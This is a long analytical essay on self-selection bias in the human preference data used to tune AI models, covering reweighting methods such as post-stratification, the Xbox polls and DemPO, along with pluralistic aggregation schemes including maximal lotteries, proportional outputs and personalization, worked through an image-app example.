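Inverse-probability weighting weights each rater by one divided by their chance of taking part. In the app, 800 of 200,000 enthusiasts (0.4%) and 200 of 800,000 casual users (0.025%) rated pictures, so the weights are 250 and 4,000. Only the ratio between the weights matters, and it is 1 to 16, the same as under post-stratification. Post-stratification requires the make-up of the population, while inverse-probability weighting requires a model of who takes part, which could use details such as how often someone opens the app. A company can build that model for its own users because it also has records of those who never rate anything, but it has no such records for the general public.

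Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because 200 casual raters now carry 80% of the total weight. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / 3,250, or about 308, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by about two-thirds. Unlike Meng's effective sample size, this one reflects only the added noise and assumes the weights have removed the bias.

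The weights remove the bias only if the casual users who rate pictures have the same tastes as those who don't. Suppose the casual raters are more like enthusiasts, and 50% of them prefer A, compared with 30% of all casual users. Weighting then lowers A's share from 66% to 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%, so the developer still picks the wrong style. This would happen if casual users who like A were 2.3 times as likely to rate pictures as other casual users, and just over 1.9 times would be enough to give A a majority. The opinions are then missing not at random, and nothing in the weighted data would reveal the error.

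Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tried post-stratification on simulated annotators who labelled tweets as offensive or not. Their population had equal numbers of two types of people, one quicker to take offence, but their skewed pool had half as many of the quicker type as of the other. The weights were 1 and 2, so the researchers duplicated every label from the smaller group. A classifier trained on the result estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. Without the duplicates, the estimates got worse as the difference between the two types increased.

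The skew hardly affected the classifier's F1 score, which measures how well it gives yes-or-no answers. A developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the right winner could likewise miss an error in the size of its scores. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, copying labels clearly helped only on ambiguous tweets.

The simulation was a favourable test, because the two types differed only in the trait that Eckman and colleagues used for weighting. They point out that weighting reduces bias only when the traits are correlated with the labels, and that real annotators sometimes give false information about themselves.

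### Why the Xbox polls worked

The best case for weighting comes from election polling. In *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) analysed a daily poll that Xbox owners could answer on their consoles in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. About 346,000 people took part. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

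Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into cells, each a combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. They then calculated

estimate = Σ (N_j × y_j) / Σ N_j

where N_j is the number of voters in cell j and y_j is Obama's estimated support in that cell. There were 176,256 cells, or about two respondents for each, so simple averages within cells would have been useless. The researchers used a multilevel regression, which predicts support in a cell from its traits and so lets well-covered cells inform the estimates for similar, sparse ones. The HUMAINE comparison of chatbots later combined a hierarchical model with census weights in much the same way.

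On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Among women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, it put Obama's support at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The error was 1.8 points or less in half the states, counting the District of Columbia as a state. The researchers did the analysis after the election, but they took the cell sizes from the 2008 exit poll, so a forecaster could have used the same method beforehand.

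In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues stress the importance of adjusting for partisanship, because it strongly predicts how people will vote. If nearly all Democrats who voted for Obama in 2008 plan to do so again, it makes little difference which of them own an Xbox. The Xbox poll asked for these details only once, before a person's first answer, so people who changed their minds during the campaign couldn't change their recorded party to match.

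The choice of traits probably mattered more than the sophisticated model. Gelman and colleagues also tried raking, a simpler method that matches the total for each trait separately. Raking removed much of the skew but seemed to overestimate Obama's support throughout. Their regression estimates were stable once the model included sex, age, state, race and party.

Party also helped to explain changes over time. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party and showed that little of the polls' movement came from people changing their minds and much of it came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates. Gelman and colleagues estimate that only 0.5% of the electorate switched from Obama to Romney in the weeks around the first debate, when Obama fell sharply in the polls, and that 0.2% switched the other way.

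Weighting by ordinary demographics has a worse record. Household Pulse's vaccination estimates were still far too high after such weighting. It would probably work poorly for an image app too, since age and sex are unlikely to predict taste in pictures nearly as well as party predicts a vote, and no census records how many people prefer glossy images.

A developer could use judgments of a few dozen reference pairs as a substitute for party affiliation. It could pay a random sample of the public to judge the pairs once, ask every new rater to judge the same pairs, and weight the raters so that their answers match the public's. This would correct for a difference in taste only if the reference pairs revealed it.

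### A panel chosen by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether weighting real preference data changes how a chatbot behaves in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Their method, DemPO, borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. The raters were 1,394 people from the PRISM dataset, and the target population was American adults. The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

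The researchers used the lottery in two ways. First, they drew one panel of 145 people, the largest that could meet the quotas, and trained a model only on that panel's choices. Second, they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each one by their probability of being drawn for a panel. The lottery makes the lowest of these probabilities as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on.

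They also trained one model on unweighted data from all the raters and another on data from 230 raters whom PRISM's makers had marked as a representative American sample. Every model started from untuned Llama 3.1 8B and went through the same number of DPO steps.

To compare the models, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model beat it 52.0% of the time. The table also shows how many of the other four models each model beat per ranking, on average.

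| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Approximate passes through the data | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None (untuned model) | – | – | – | 1.49 |

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters improve the model, and that it is better to ensure representativeness when collecting preferences than to correct for a lack of it later. But they drew their panel from existing data, so both of their methods are corrections made after collection.

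Their own mathematics also makes the panel's large lead puzzling. Let L_i be the average training penalty on rater i's choices, and π_i the probability that the lottery picks that rater. A panel's training objective is the mean of L_i over its 145 members. Averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, this becomes

(1/145) × Σ π_i L_i

which is exactly the objective for the weighted model. Each panel is therefore a noisy version of the weighted dataset, with a tenth as many choices. If representativeness were the main cause of the gain, the weighted model should have done roughly as well as the panel's model, or better.

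Luck could explain this result, because the researchers trained on a single panel, and its 145 members may have happened to make choices that suited the test. The 95% confidence interval, 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects variation among the rankings, not among panels. The five models finished in the same order when Sana and colleagues repeated the training with two smaller versions of Llama, but this doesn't show whether a different panel would have led to the same result.

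With the number of training steps fixed, the panel's model also trained on each choice more often, about 20 times compared with about twice for the weighted model. The two models trained on small datasets also moved further from their starting point. Sana and colleagues retrained those two for fewer steps to match the size of the change in the others. The ranking stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the unweighted model shrank by only about 6%. This is good evidence that the size of the change doesn't explain the lead. But even the shorter run went through the panel's data about 12 times, so repetition could still have helped.

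The most informative control would draw several panels of 145 raters at random, without quotas, and train a model on each for the same number of steps. If these models also beat the unweighted one about 60% of the time, representativeness would have had little to do with the gain. The paper reports no such comparison. The result for PRISM's American sample also doesn't show whether representativeness mattered, because that dataset was both representative and small.

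The weighted model is a better guide to what weighting can do, since it was trained on the same choices as the unweighted model for about the same number of passes. Its two-point gain was small (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and some of it could come from limiting the influence of heavy raters rather than from demographics. The weighted version first gave each rater equal influence, however many comparisons they had made, while the unweighted version counted every comparison equally.

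It is also unclear how well the panel represented Americans, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States and 27 were in Britain. A British rater of the right age, religion and education could fill an American quota but may want different things from a chatbot than an American would. The quotas applied to one trait at a time, so the panel could have had the right number of young people and of graduates but the wrong number of young graduates.

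No Americans judged the answers. GPT-5.2 ranked the same answers five times and its rankings mostly agreed with one another, but this consistency doesn't show that the public would agree with it. The test was about principles of behaviour, so it provides little evidence on whether weighting would change a model's style.

### Which answers draw feedback

Users are more likely to react to some answers than to others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* describes ImplicitRM, a method that tries to correct for this in behaviour such as copying. In its model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act on it.

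ImplicitRM learns two numbers for each answer: p, the chance that a user likes it, and q, the chance that a user acts in that situation. If a user didn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If 80% of users would like a factual answer and q is 0.9, there is a 29% chance that a user who didn't copy the answer still liked it. For an equally well-liked answer in a casual conversation, where q is 0.05, the chance is 79%. Training then treats each uncopied answer as a mixture of a like and a dislike in those proportions, updates p and q, and repeats.

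The paper tested this on three datasets of explicit ratings by hiding most of the positive ones, as if users had liked those answers without reacting. On one of them, UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated every missing reaction as a dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings. ImplicitRM explained 52%, and the best of 14 other methods explained 48%. When q was held fixed, so that ImplicitRM could not learn which answers draw reactions, it explained 39%.

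Real logs could be much harder to work with than simulated ones. In the simulations, users reacted to at least 10% of the answers they liked, while only about 0.1% of Meta AI's replies received a heart. A more basic difficulty is that the copy rate reveals only the product of two chances, the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that a user who likes it copies it. An answer that 80% of users like and a tenth of those users copy has the same copy rate as one that 10% like and four-fifths of those copy. The paper's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has already estimated these chances correctly. The proof also assumes that a copy always means approval, so someone who copies a bad answer to show a friend would count as satisfied.

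ImplicitRM doesn't correct for which *users* give feedback, since it uses only the prompt and the answer. If enthusiasts do most of the copying, it will learn what enthusiasts like. A developer could in principle combine it with user weights, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Inattentive users and unusual ones

Some users may deserve less weight because they click without reading. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless votes. The company generates the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other, and tracks how often each user prefers the stronger one:

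P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Someone clicking at random picks the stronger model 50% of the time. The company estimates η for each user and trains only on the votes of the more attentive ones.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each, using a reward model to simulate an attentive person. They removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and tuned a language model with DPO on the remaining votes. Its win rate against the untuned model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than without the filter. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference, because attentive and careless users then looked identical. The filter would also help little on a site like Arena, where the average early voter cast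 fewer than three votes.

A larger problem is that the main version of the method assumes μ is the same for everyone. In the image app, suppose the stronger model draws style A, and the company sets μ at 70% because its experts share the enthusiasts' taste. Casual users pick that model only 30% of the time. The formula doesn't account for sincere disagreement, so it would estimate their attentiveness as zero and remove them, whereas post-stratification counts them 16 times as heavily as enthusiasts. Style A's share would then rise to 70%, further from the true 38% than the raw votes were.

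Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the assumption doesn't hold. It might be safer to check raters by showing them the same pair twice, with the order reversed. Someone with unusual taste should mostly give the same answer, while someone clicking at random will contradict themselves half the time. Cai and Li consider repeated judgments impractical on a platform where users choose their own prompts, but an image app could occasionally repeat an old pair.

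### Choosing the target

To choose weights, the developer must also decide whom the preference data should represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that this depends on the raters' role. If their job is to apply the designers' judgment on a larger scale, they should think like the designers, and it doesn't matter whether they resemble the public. If they are there to provide evidence of what the public prefers, a representative pool is the natural choice. If they have a right to decide, like members of a small legislature, the paper argues that this authority can only come from being a random and representative sample.

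The paper leaves matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, largely to the designers, because the company owns the product and has an interest in how it sounds. Raters may know more than the designers about what customers like, but the company has no moral duty to consult anyone else. Leaving style to the designers seems reasonable while people can choose among products with different styles, but less so if the main generators all adopt the same style. For political controversies, the paper recommends giving representative raters the authority to decide.

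The paper calls it self-defeating for a developer to seek community standards and then remove raters who disagree with the designers. Cai and Li's filter could remove such raters, because they suggest that engineers or language experts could supply the judgments used to estimate μ.

Many developers would choose their own users as the target population, and weighting to all adults could then make the data worse. Zou (2026) makes this argument in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* about a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Adults in general are older and less educated than AI users, so weighting the survey to all adults would overrepresent older and less educated users. Zou instead estimated the make-up of the user population from census data and published rates of AI use by age and education.

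The choice of target population can make a large difference. According to Pew, 66% of American adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. If the two groups were the same size and made up the whole population, 26% of users would be in the older group. Weighting users to match all adults would raise that share to 50%, almost doubling the influence of each older user. This weighting would be a mistake for a company interested in its present users.

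For a company that hopes to sell to everyone, 50% is the right share, but the older users then have to represent the 77% of their age group who don't use chatbots. They may be no more typical of their age group than the casual users who chose to rate pictures are of casual users.

Zou's weights also reduced the effective sample size much less than those in the image app example. Adjusting for age, education and industry reduced it from 1,999 to about 1,300, a loss of about a third. The loss was smaller partly because the sample already resembled the target fairly well. But its members came from Prolific's opt-in panel, and the weights can't correct for whatever else sets that panel apart from other AI users.

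The target population can also be another self-selected group. *HPSv3* sorted prompts into 12 categories, matched their proportions to those in JourneyDB, a public collection of Midjourney users' pictures, and describes the result as more representative. These proportions reflect what Midjourney's users ask for. That may be a sensible target for a similar product, but those users may ask for fewer diagrams and more fantasy scenes than the public would.

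Matching the mix of prompts to one population doesn't make the judgments represent that population. The judgments used to train the reward model came from other groups. About a third of its 1.5 million training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney users. Almost 89% of the annotators for the project's own dataset were between 18 and 40, which the paper presents as an advantage for capturing the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

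### The privacy cost

A developer can't weight raters by traits it hasn't recorded, and the most useful traits may be the most sensitive. Reweighting the Xbox polls required respondents' party and past vote. DemPO used traits including religion and marital status, which was possible only because PRISM had published unusually detailed information about its raters. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that this use of demographic data raises concerns about privacy and misuse.

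Removing names gives limited protection when the traits are this detailed. With about two Xbox respondents for every cell, a person's sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and past vote could often identify them. Gelman and colleagues say the respondents' identifiers were anonymous, so the researchers could follow a person from one poll to the next but couldn't link the answers to an Xbox account. Preference data can reveal more than a daily poll answer because it includes prompts, and people tell chatbots about their health and relationships.

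Zou's survey suggests that users care about who sees their conversations. In an experiment where people chose between imaginary subscription plans, they valued a guarantee that no human would review their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than any other feature tested. The experiment didn't measure what they would want in return for disclosing their age or religion. But if the users who care most about privacy refuse to answer such questions, or stop rating altogether, asking for these details to correct for self-selection will introduce more self-selection.

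A company could reduce the risk by using broad categories and deleting the traits after calculating the weights. Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing the weights alone can still raise confidentiality concerns. In the image app, for example, anyone who saw a weight of 4 could tell that the rater was a casual user. Deleting the traits also prevents the company from calculating new weights if its users change or it chooses a different target population.

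## Combining preferences without a single taste

An ordinary reward model reduces raters' choices to one score per output, even if the developer weights the raters perfectly. Pluralistic aggregation combines preferences in a way that preserves differences in taste. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging puts minority groups at a disadvantage at the stage where the developer designs the training objective, and that later fixes treat only the symptoms.

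### What a single score hides

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, given unlimited data from people with different tastes, favours outputs in order of their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers an output to a random alternative from the dataset. Reward models built on the Bradley–Terry formula behave similarly.

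A high Borda count doesn't guarantee high average satisfaction. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of people slightly prefer one reply to another, scoring them 1 and 0.5, while the remaining 10% find the first reply offensive and score it −10. The first reply's average score is −0.1, but it wins 56% of comparisons because offended people's votes count no more than anyone else's.

The count also depends on which outputs the developer compared. Another of the paper's examples has three outputs, which could be a glossy picture, a plain one and a sketch, and two equally large groups of people:

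| | Glossy | Plain | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's scores | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group's scores | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Each picture's share of votes in a contest comes from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each group and averaging the results. The plain picture beats the glossy one 50.2% of the time and beats the sketch 52.0% of the time. The glossy picture beats the sketch 57.5% of the time, so it gains more from comparisons with sketches than the plain picture does.

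Suppose sketches make up 2% of the outputs in the dataset and the other two styles share the rest equally. The plain picture's Borda count is then 50.14% and the glossy one's is 50.05%, so DPO favours the plain one. If sketches make up 4% and everyone's tastes stay the same, the glossy picture leads by 50.20% to 50.18%. DPO then favours the glossy one, even though the change was only in the number of sketches, which neither group likes best.

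This example is very close to a tie, so Shirali and colleagues also examined 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. They estimated how much each political group liked each answer, then varied how often the answers would appear in comparisons. The order of the answers changed for 20% of questions, and the top answer changed for 9%. These results suggest the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. In an image app, a change in what users request could alter which style wins, even if the raters represent the public perfectly.

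A developer can't tell from votes that aren't linked to individual voters which output has the highest average score, because populations that rate different outputs highest on average can produce the same vote shares. If the developer knows which choices came from the same person, they can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct for it. This would be possible with Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user IDs, but not with Reddit's vote totals.

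A developer could recover the best average exactly by having someone from each group judge every pair and training only on the pairs where all the groups agreed. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three groups, no direct method like DPO can use the other pairs and still be guaranteed to find that average. In their test with simulated raters who liked long, short or medium-length text, a reward model trained on the unanimous judgments agreed with the true average 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. A developer who wants to use all the data can train a separate reward model for each group and average their scores, but has to pay to train and store each one.

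Raters often disagree in real preference data. Xu and colleagues cite research that found disagreement in over 30% of examples in two public datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error. They recommend that developers publish each rater's judgment instead of only the average or majority verdict. This would let others try different ways of combining the judgments.

### Protecting the worst-off group

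Maximizing the average score can still leave a minority with nothing it likes. MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to prevent this, trains a separate reward model for each group of raters, then tunes the generator to raise the score of whichever group is worst off.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an earlier test of this method on film reviews. Most of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews, and a minority preferred concise ones. The generator served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority supplied roughly 20% of the data. With a smaller share, the minority's reward model had too few choices to learn from, so the generator was tuned to a poor estimate of what the minority wanted. Self-selection can make this worse by shrinking an already small group.

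Mukherjee and colleagues improved the results by assuming that groups share many preferences. Their method learns common features from everyone's choices, and uses each group's choices only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. It raised win rates by up to 20% over the original method. It would presumably help less if a minority cared about something the majority's choices didn't reveal.

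Shirali and colleagues raise the more basic objection that comparisons reveal the gaps between a group's scores but not where its scale starts, and the choice of worst-off group depends on that starting point. Suppose one group scores glossy pictures 2 and plain ones 0, and another scores glossy pictures 0 and plain ones 2. A generator tuned to protect the worst-off group would produce an even mix of the two. If the first group's scores were 12 and 10, its members would make the same choices, but the second group would always appear worse off and the generator would produce only plain pictures. A developer could make the scales comparable by measuring each group's gain from the same untuned generator, but that is a decision about fairness that can't be settled from the votes.

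### Lotteries among models

A maximal lottery assigns each model or output a probability of being chosen, rather than a score. These probabilities ensure that the chosen one wins, on average, at least half of its contests against any fixed rival. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, no ranking can represent their preferences, but a maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance.

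Maximal lotteries help with circular preferences but not with minority preferences. If one model beats every other, even narrowly, it gets a probability of 100%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when two outputs are nearly tied, a model trained toward a maximal lottery always produces the slightly more popular one. Ordinary preference tuning does the same when it has no penalty for drifting from the original model.

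Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed robust lotteries in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. Their method calculates win rates separately for each group of voters, allows the groups' weights to shift by a chosen amount, and finds the lottery with the best result under the least favourable weights. Suppose 60% of voters always want glossy pictures and 40% always want plain ones. If the weights can shift by 10 percentage points, the robust lottery still chooses only glossy pictures. If they can shift by 20 points, 25% of the pictures are plain, and if any weights are possible, half are.

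Khalaf and colleagues tested this on Arena's votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery always chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious robust lottery split its choices among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries did better with the least satisfied language groups and slightly worse with the most satisfied ones. They also helped the worst-served ethnic groups in HUMAINE's data.

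The most cautious lottery ignores how large each group is, so in the two-style example, half of the pictures would be plain even if only 1% of voters wanted plain ones. A developer has to decide how far the groups' weights can plausibly shift. Khalaf and colleagues offer a formula for this based on sample size, but it assumes voters are a random sample of the target population, so it doesn't cover the shifts that self-selection causes.

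### A leaderboard with room for minorities

Leaderboards have a related problem, since a user who tries only the top few models may find none that suits them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, A to F. In one population, 60% of people rank them from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. The top three on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard are A, B and C, the three that the 40% like least. The paper also constructs a second population with the same results in every pairwise contest, but in which everyone's favourite is A, B or C. A leaderboard built only from the overall results of each contest can't distinguish the two populations.

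Their alternative aims for *local stability*. A list of the top k models is locally stable if there is no model outside it that more than 1/k of users prefer to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer F to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of one-third, so F or a similar model should replace one of them.

The method builds a stable list by picking models that satisfy a large share of users, setting those users aside, and repeating the process for the rest. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that at most about 16/k of users can then prefer any one outside model to the whole list of k models. The guarantee is weak because this limit is 100% or more for lists of up to 16 models. The guarantee for a full ranking is even weaker.

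In simulations, the method did much better than the guarantee. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from Arena and simulated voters whose rankings varied around the real rankings for 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley–Terry top five was unstable in two of the three simulations, while the new rankings were stable at every length. However, the simulations treat each kind of prompt as coming from a different kind of person, and many real users ask for both code and recipes.

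The main drawback is that each user has to make several comparisons. The site also has to choose later pairs based on the earlier answers. Arena's early voters cast too few votes on average for this, so to use the method, the site would have to change how it collects votes as well as how it counts them.

### Outputs in proportion to tastes

A generator can also serve minorities by varying its outputs. Kim and colleagues propose producing each output roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise votes give only an upper limit on that share. If 40% of people prefer plain pictures to glossy ones, at most 40% can have plain as their favourite style. The method finds each output's lowest vote share against any rival and makes the output's probability proportional to it.

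With two styles, a 60–40 split in taste leads to a 60–40 split in the pictures. With three, the votes may not show how many people like each style best. Suppose half of the raters rank glossy first, sketches second and plain last, while the other half rank plain first, sketches second and glossy last. Each pair of styles then ties, so the method produces each style a third of the time, although nobody likes sketches best. The votes would look the same if people were evenly divided among all six rankings, in which case a third would like sketches best.

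Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary preference tuning, without a penalty for drift, beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time but gave some people's favourites no chance of appearing. The proportional method beat a random film 60% of the time, and every group's favourite appeared at least 49% as often as the group's size would justify. Developers can adjust a setting to choose a compromise between the two.

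In tests with a language model on invented questions about favourite colours, the proportional method won 62% of comparisons with the untuned model, while DPO won 86%. The gap was smaller on ordinary requests, where GPT-4.1 stood in for people with different tastes in style. There the proportional method won 84.0% and DPO won 84.8%, but the worst-represented group got 50% of its fair share under the proportional method instead of 38%.

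Whether proportional output serves users better depends on how many outputs they see. In the two-style example, a user who receives one picture at random gets their preferred style 52% of the time, compared with 60% if every picture is glossy. But if the app shows four pictures, as Midjourney does, about 93% of users will see at least one in the style they want. The case for proportional output is therefore much stronger for a grid of pictures than for a single chatbot reply.

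### Options that nobody saw

None of these methods can recover a preference unless raters have seen outputs that differ in the relevant way. If a generator draws glossy pictures 98% of the time, only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs contain one glossy picture and one plain one. The other pairs give almost no information about who prefers which style. Optimizing strongly for one group of raters can therefore make other tastes harder to discover in the next round.

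*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in language models. YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for the study in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples designed to represent each country. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. The researchers selected three to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3.

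In every country, participants' choices varied widely. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all of the models' English answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The range of values in those answers covered only 41% of participants' preferences. This figure may overstate the mismatch somewhat, because the main analysis left out cases where people chose the ordinary answer.

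Drawing more answers independently from the same model doesn't help much. On average, only 15% of sets of four independent answers included at least one that leaned toward traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

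The researchers then tested whether training could teach Llama models a particular set of values, using prompts from PRISM. GPT-4o acted as a rater with those values and chose between candidate answers. When the answers came independently from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance. When one model wrote deliberately varied answers, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged these final comparisons, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the difference. But because the researchers used the same judge throughout, the gap between the two win rates is good evidence that the choice of candidates was the obstacle.

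Zhang and colleagues used this kind of sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same outputs. The annotators had a wider choice than raters for most datasets, but they still represent people who sign up with a data-labelling platform, and only 2,215 of them belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

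### Personalization

A developer can avoid some of these compromises by giving different people different outputs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how to do this for overlapping groups, such as women, people under 30 and French speakers. Its method, GLHF, keeps a mix of outputs for each group, combines the mixes for all the groups a person belongs to, and updates them after that person makes one comparison.

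GLHF has a proven guarantee that no fixed mix of outputs would beat its choices by more than a small margin in any of the groups. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters in the group. For a group that makes up 1% of raters, it is about ten times as large as for the whole pool.

The guarantee about satisfaction is weaker, because a choice shows which output someone prefers but not how much they prefer it. Even if people choose correctly 99% of the time when the difference in satisfaction is as large as it can be, a group could, in the worst case, get only 43% of the satisfaction that its best fixed mix would provide. GLHF did much better than this in a test based on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group would have gotten 8% more satisfaction from its best fixed mix than from GLHF, and 28% more than from a maximal lottery.

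Midjourney goes further and builds profiles for individual users. The company explained that prompts leave many details undefined, and that its algorithms had filled these gaps with "preferences" of their own, which generally reflect the combined preferences and biases of the Midjourney community (The Decoder, *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images in your preferred style*). Its chief executive, David Holz, gave a similar explanation for the "Midjourney look" (The Decoder, *Midjourney gets personalized models, v7 before summer, video by end of year*).

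With personalization, the generator uses the user's own ratings to fill in details the prompt leaves out. Midjourney later said that a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200, although 2,000 would still improve it. The margin of error on a single two-way preference is about 15 percentage points after 40 ratings and 7 after 200. A profile covers many preferences, so a new profile probably relies heavily on what other users like.

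This matters for people who never rate anything. Midjourney's *Personalization*, written for version 6, says that users can apply their own profile only after ranking enough pairs. Everyone else presumably gets the default style, which reflects the combined taste of the people who did rate. This works worst for people with unusual tastes who don't want to rank pictures. They can enter the code for another user's profile or, in later versions, upload pictures to a "moodboard" that guides the style. But these options also take effort, and casual users are probably less likely to find them.

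Midjourney turned personalization on by default in version 7 and required people to rate around 200 images before using the model, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model In Nearly a Year*. A requirement like this could greatly reduce self-selection among the model's users, since all of them have to give feedback. But it could also drive away people who find rating tedious, and some of the rest may click carelessly to finish sooner. Midjourney has since introduced an interface it describes as faster, where users scroll through a list of images instead of comparing two at a time.

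Researchers outside the company struggle to test how well such profiles work. Abdal (2026), in *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, built a benchmark from about 10,000 invented people because privacy concerns make real users' data inaccessible. Results from Pick-a-Pic's heaviest users may not apply to someone who has rated only a dozen pictures.

Personalization doesn't settle every disagreement about style, because a company still has to choose a default for new users. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, but this is a weak objection to personalizing how a picture looks.

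### Curation by declared taste

The report on the image generator FLUX.1 Krea argues that a small group with a declared taste should curate the preference data, which is nearly the opposite of broad representation. On this view, a generator should have a recognisable style, and people who dislike it can use a different generator.

Combining everyone's choices can disappoint, as an example from Shirali and colleagues shows. Suppose a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium-length ones. Medium-length summaries narrowly beat each of the others, so DPO favours them, even though they have the lowest average score. Similarly, if some people love minimalist pictures and others love ornate ones, the compromise could be a moderately busy picture that few people love, whereas a curator would satisfy at least one group.

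Curation also takes little time. McAllister and colleagues tuned a generator with only a few hours of one author's choices. Self-selection is not a sampling error if the developer doesn't claim to represent anyone else.

This argument depends on the declaration. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor also reflected a small group's taste, but other developers used its scores as a general measure of quality, and many people who used the resulting generators had no way of knowing whose taste they were getting. If every curator comes from the same design schools and image apps, users will find little difference in taste between brands. For a company with one general-purpose product, I expect personalization or a varied grid of pictures to serve more people.

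### People who are missing from the pool

Suppose that 60% of the public always want glossy pictures, that 40% always want plain ones, and that both groups feel equally strongly. Suppose also that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to and has enough data to learn both groups' tastes. The table shows the share of a generator's pictures that would be plain under different rules, depending on how many of the raters want plain ones.

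| Rule | 40% of raters want plain | 10% of raters want plain | No raters want plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always produce the most popular style | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Match outputs to tastes | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Protect the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Robust lottery, any weights possible | 50% | 50% | 0% |

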